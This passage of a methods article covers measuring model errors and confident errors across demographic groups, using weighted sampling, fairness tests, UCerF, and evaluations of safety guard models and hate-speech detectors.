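| Group, confident | 15,000 | 1.5% | 225 | 9 | 600 |
| Others, low confidence | 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 | 120 | 20,000 |
| Others, confident | 880,000 | 0.1% | 880 | 11 | 11,000 |

The last column shows the errors found divided by the selection probability, so an error with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 errors. The estimated error rate is 2,000/20,000, or 10%, for the group, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points, and 3.2% for everyone else. The whole sample takes 1,805 labels, less than a tenth of 19,200.

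Without the weights, the error rates would be 11.4% and 8.9%. The gap between the groups would appear to be 2.5 points instead of 6.8, because low-confidence cases are far more common in the sample than in the data, especially among everyone else.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted estimate of this kind and cites a proof that the unweighted average is biased. *ProEval* (2026) gives two versions of the weights, a simple one based on the selection probability and one that accounts for the pool shrinking as the evaluator draws cases. In 1,000 trials in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the average error of the weighted estimates was close to zero, while a plain average of the same cases was biased.

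The random part gives every case some chance of selection, including confident errors. The group-targeted part makes the estimate for the group precise, but the evaluator has to know or estimate who belongs to the group before choosing cases. An estimate is enough if the evaluator records each case's selection probability and then finds out which group each selected person really belongs to. Members whom the estimate misses will have a low chance of selection and a large weight, which widens the margin of error.

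### How many uncertain cases?

The low-confidence part of the sample provides more errors to study, and it also makes the estimate more precise if it isn't too large. With 325 random members of the group, the margin of error would have been 3.3 points instead of 2.9. But if 260 of the 325 had been low-confidence cases, the margin would have grown to 3.8 points, because only 65 labels would have been left for the confident predictions, which make up three quarters of the group.

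Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to label mainly uncertain cases and still get valid confidence intervals. Their estimate uses the model's prediction f for every case and corrects it wherever there is a label y:

estimate = average of [f + (y − f) × s/π]

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) explains how labeling fewer of the cases where the model is confident can go wrong. A case with true label y, prediction f and probability π of being labeled adds (y − f)²(1/π − 1) to the variance of the estimate. Confident errors are the worst case because the prediction is far from the truth and the model's high confidence makes π tiny. At π = 0.001, the multiplier on the squared error is 999.

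In a survey of Americans' views of a presidential candidate, choosing uncertain respondents gave less precise results than choosing respondents at random when the predictive model had trained on little data. Choosing uncertain texts also often gave wide intervals when GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its own confidence.

Their remedy mixes the two kinds of sampling. In its simplest form, the selection probability is

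π_mixed = (1 − ρ)π + ρ × (uniform probability)

and ρ moves towards 1 when labelled data suggest that the confidence is unreliable. Across their experiments, the mixture was essentially never worse than either kind of sampling alone. The theoretical guarantee is for large samples, and a poor choice of settings can still put too much or too little weight on uncertainty.

Berrada and colleagues use a second language model to choose test cases, favouring those where it predicts that the tested model will have a high loss. This typically reduced the error of the estimated loss by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. One exception was a data set with many wrong labels. None of these experiments measured performance by demographic group.

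Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, choose queries specifically to estimate the gap between groups, meaning the difference in how well a model ranks, say, toxic comments above harmless ones. They train small models to imitate the audited one. Among the imitations that fit the scores seen so far, they find the two with the largest and smallest gaps, then query the audited model on the texts where those two disagree most. For a toxicity model with a deliberately large gap, this method took 144 queries to reach an average error of 0.02, while sampling balanced across groups took 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, matching biographies to occupations, their method took 340 queries and balanced sampling took 1,748.

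The method reduces the number of model queries but not the cost of labelling, since it assumes the evaluator already has correct answers and group labels. It suits an outside auditor who pays for each query to a commercial model, but it would save little for a hospital whose main expense is doctors' diagnoses.

### Why uncertain cases are not enough

Weighting can't correct a test set that contains only uncertain cases, because no weight can represent confident cases that had no chance of being selected. In the example above, such a test would measure error rates of 28% for the group and 20% for everyone else. If the model were wrong about 40% of the group's confident cases instead of 4%, the test would still measure 28%, but the group's overall error rate would be 37% instead of 10%.

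Finding confident errors takes a large sample when they are rare. If 1% of confident predictions are wrong, an evaluator needs to check about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Checking a set of uncertain cases takes less work and is useful for studying how a model fails, but the set is a poor basis for comparing models because its cases were selected for one model's low confidence.

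### What to report for each group

The example also shows why one number per group is not enough. Suppose the model assigns 0.75 confidence to its low-confidence predictions and 0.98 to the rest, and abstains on the low-confidence ones.

| Measure | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 90.0% | 96.8% |
| Coverage | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 96.0% | 98.8% |
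| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +2.3 points | −1.2 points |
| Confident errors as a share of all cases | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Confident errors as a share of all errors | 30% | 35% |

Accuracy shows which group the model gets wrong most often, and coverage shows which group more often has to wait for another decision. AUROC shows how well a review sorted by confidence would find a group's errors. Grimbly's coverage-to-match-risk combines accuracy and ranking in one number, but it doesn't replace them, because a low value could come from low accuracy or poor ranking.

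For calibration, the direction matters as well as the size: this model is overconfident about the small group but slightly underconfident overall.

The groups rank in opposite orders on the two confident-error rates. Members of the small group are nearly three times as likely to get a confident wrong answer, but a smaller share of the errors about them are confident. Confident errors as a share of all cases are the better measure of risk to a person, while confident errors as a share of all errors show how much a review of uncertain cases would miss. A report that gives only one rate should at least say which.

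An evaluation should report these figures with their counts and margins of error. The sample of 1,805 contains only nine confident errors about the small group, so the 4% error rate among confident predictions about that group has a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%. Adding unlabelled cases, as Gao and Gronsbell did, can make such estimates more precise.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend evaluating as many demographic groups as are known, even if the model trains with coarser categories. They also warn that comparing pairs of groups can hide information. Accuracies of 60%, 90%, 90% and 90% have the same largest gap as accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, but in the first case only one group falls behind, while in the second every group has a different accuracy. In their tests on US census data, groups with higher rates of the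 desirable outcome also tended to have higher true positive rates, even when training included fairness constraints.

### When is a group too small to test?

A fixed limit such as "no gap above 10 points" applies the same standard to a group of ten people as to a group of ten thousand. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a statistical test that changes with the size of the group. The paper applies the test mainly to the difference in the share of favourable predictions between a group and everyone else.

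The method counts favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the difference in favourable prediction rates. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which first treats all rates as equally likely, updates their probabilities with the counts, and simulates the range of plausible differences. In both cases, it reports a disparity only if the 95% interval excludes zero.

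Suppose 30% of the population gets an unfavourable prediction, and so do six people in a group of ten. The plausible range for the group's rate is then about 31% to 83%. The whole range is above 30%, so the test reports a disparity. If the population's rate were 50%, the test would report a disparity only if at least nine of the ten got an unfavourable prediction. If the population's rate were 90%, the test could not detect a disadvantage in any group of fewer than 35, even if every member got an unfavourable prediction.

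Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a fixed limit of 10 points on COMPAS and the Adult income data, randomly dividing each dataset 20 times. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of the divisions, while the test never did. For a large group in the Adult data, the test detected a disparity that the fixed limit missed.

The method also works for error rates, but the starting assumption then matters more. If a model is wrong about 10% of people, three errors in a group of ten would be enough for the Bayesian version to report a disparity. A group with the same 10% error rate would have three or more errors by chance about 7% of the time.

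For a group that passes, a report should give the interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. For a very large group, a statistically significant gap may be too small to matter. The evaluator still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### What does a gap mean?

A real difference in accuracy between groups can arise without a flaw in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs unequally when groups differ in their mix of cases. Suppose such a model gets 5% of clear cases and 40% of ambiguous cases wrong. If 20% of younger patients' cases and 50% of older patients' cases are ambiguous, the error rate is 12% for younger patients and 22.5% for older patients.

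Their controlled evaluation compares a group's performance with that of the whole population after giving the population the group's mix of cases:

unexplained gap = group's performance − population's performance, weighted to match the group

If half of the weighted cases are ambiguous, the population's error rate is also 22.5%, so the unexplained gap is zero. The right choice of what to match on depends on why the groups differ. Matching on the recorded features is suitable if the same features lead to the same outcomes in every group. Matching on the outcome is suitable if the groups differ only in how common the outcome is and the model doesn't use group membership.

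Matching on the model's score is the comparison most directly related to confidence. It tests whether predictions with the same score are equally likely to be right in every group. But a bad model can pass this test by giving every prediction 0.6 confidence and being right 60% of the time in each group, even though a better model might be right 95% of the time for one of them.

The same weakness affects matching on features, and it matters most for underrepresented groups. Suppose the ambiguous cases in the example are difficult only because the model trained on too few of them. Older patients have more of these cases, so the shortage harms them more, yet a matched comparison would show no gap. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled comparisons alongside the ordinary ones. Reporting the raw gap takes no extra work and shows the harm while its cause is still uncertain.

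Biased selection is harder to fix. If the data include only some of the people the model will serve, and inclusion depends on both group and outcome, neither comparison is reliable without assumptions about the selection process. A planned sample of uncertain cases avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the selection probabilities, but those probabilities are unknown when, for example, the missing people are patients who never came to the hospital.

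### Combining correctness and certainty

*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single measure, UCerF, for language models. It compares a model's behaviour on pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention. In the paper's tests, the texts in each pair differ in a pronoun's gender, and the model has to identify which of two occupations the pronoun refers to.

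With k possible answers and an entropy of H bits, the model's certainty is

c = (k − 2^H) / (k − 1)

This is 1 if the model is sure and 0 if all answers are equally likely. The score D is c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, and the fairness of the pair is

U = 1 − ½ |D_A − D_B|

In one sentence, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" thoroughness. The model Falcon-40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83.0% and "physician" 1.7%, so D was 0.90. When the pronoun was "his", the probabilities were 38.6% and 37.1%, and D was 0.00. Both answers were right, so an accuracy comparison would show no difference, but U was only 0.55. A small change in wording or randomness in sampling could have made the model wrong about the male nurse.

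UCerF measures how equally a model treats groups, not how accurate it is, so a model that is confidently wrong about both groups gets a perfect 1. Pythia-1B was the least accurate of ten models tested on SynthBias, a set of 31,756 sentences built by Wang and colleagues, yet it ranked first for fairness on sentences with a clear answer. It answered 64.5% of these correctly and was often unsure. Llama-3-70B answered 86.4% correctly and ranked third.

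UCerF is more useful for flagging a model such as Mistral-7B, which ranked fifth for accuracy but last for fairness. The UCerF paper attributes this result to overconfidence in biased predictions. Its comparison with an older fairness measure, equalized odds, is less reliable. For both Llama models, the equalized-odds value on this data set is identical to the accuracy, which suggests a copying error. An evaluator can use UCerF to find pairs worth examining, but should also report accuracy and confident errors for each group.

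### Confident errors in safety classifiers

Companies use guard models to decide whether a request to a language model, or the model's response, is unsafe. A guard can make an error by letting through something dangerous or blocking something harmless. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measure confident errors as the share of all test cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence.

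Some of the most accurate guards made many confident errors. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it made substantially more confident errors than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which ranked almost as well. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text instead of predicting the label directly. Its calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

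Calibration error alone can understate how serious a model's confident errors are. Llama Guard 4's calibration error, 0.127, was slightly lower than Qwen3Guard's, but its average log loss was 1.69, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard. Log loss grows quickly with misplaced confidence: a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence has a log loss of 2.3, and one given with 0.999 confidence has a log loss of 6.9. A safety evaluation that reports calibration should therefore also report log loss or the rate of confident errors.

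Wang and Song (2026) tested demographic groups, which Lek and colleagues didn't. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, they asked four recent language models to detect hate speech. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and inserted seven target groups in turn into each one: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a difference in errors must come from the group named.

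All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.2%, which was 8.3 percentage points more than its average miss rate for the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. The models often described a missed sentence about women, such as "I really can't stand women like you", as personal dislike, but correctly labelled the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group.

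Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The excess fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Confidence predicted errors well for some models, with an AUROC of 0.93 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.90 for DeepSeek. It did much worse for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, with an AUROC of 0.78, and 84% of that model's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more. But MiniMax missed only two hateful sentences about women. Many of its errors were on texts that quote hate speech to challenge it, and these affected all groups alike. The gap for women was larger in DeepSeek, even though its confidence predicted errors well, so good overall error prediction doesn't guarantee that a model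 protects all groups equally.

### Consequences for human review

If a platform sent moderators only the MiniMax verdicts with confidence below 0.9, the moderators would see 16% of the errors. They might also conclude that the model's verdicts are usually either correct or reasonably low in confidence, because they would never see its high-confidence errors.

Sending low-confidence predictions to moderators would not close Hy4's gap in miss rates either. Wang and Song found no systematic difference between groups in the average confidence of the model's errors. If a threshold sent half of each group's missed sentences to moderators, and they corrected every one, the miss rate would fall from 9.2% to 4.6% for women and from about 0.9% to 0.45% for the other groups. The gap in percentage points would halve, but hateful sentences about women would still be missed ten times as often. The similar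 averages suggest but do not prove that a threshold would catch the same share of errors in each group, and Wang and Song did not report results for separate thresholds.

A better queue would include some confident verdicts chosen at random, with texts about groups the model is known to protect badly more likely to be picked. If the platform records the selection probabilities, it can also use the moderators' decisions as labels for a weighted estimate of each group's error rate. However, moderators would spend time on verdicts that are mostly right, and when extra referrals delay a decision, they can burden the people concerned.

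### Tests that swap the identity

Wang and Song's design can find a confident error about a group without using demographic records or relying on the model's confidence. Each of the 421 templates has a label that applies to all seven of its versions, so the evaluator doesn't have to label the 2,947 texts one by one.

Swapping identities also separates the effect of a group's name from differences in the texts about it. In the full set of texts, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. In identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms were for reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. Both figures are worth reporting, because the name alone has a smaller effect but the raw rate reflects a real problem for people who use such words about themselves.

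Recording the confidence for every version of a sentence can reveal differences that the verdicts don't show. If a hateful sentence gets a probability of 0.95 when it names one group and 0.55 when it names another, the verdict is the same, but a platform that automatically removes only posts above 0.9 would remove only the first. Comparing the models with each other adds less. All four were wrong in 26 cases, when independent errors would have produced about three, so their agreement didn't prove they were right. Nearly all of these cases were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, which the models call hate speech and the benchmark does not.

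The templates are short and artificial, and the results come from four models by Chinese developers tested in English. The test also measures how a model treats texts about a group, not texts by its members. An evaluator can replace "women" with "Muslims" in a sentence, but no equally simple edit turns a photograph of a disease on light skin into a faithful photograph of the same disease on dark skin. For such cases, the evaluator still needs labelled examples from the group.
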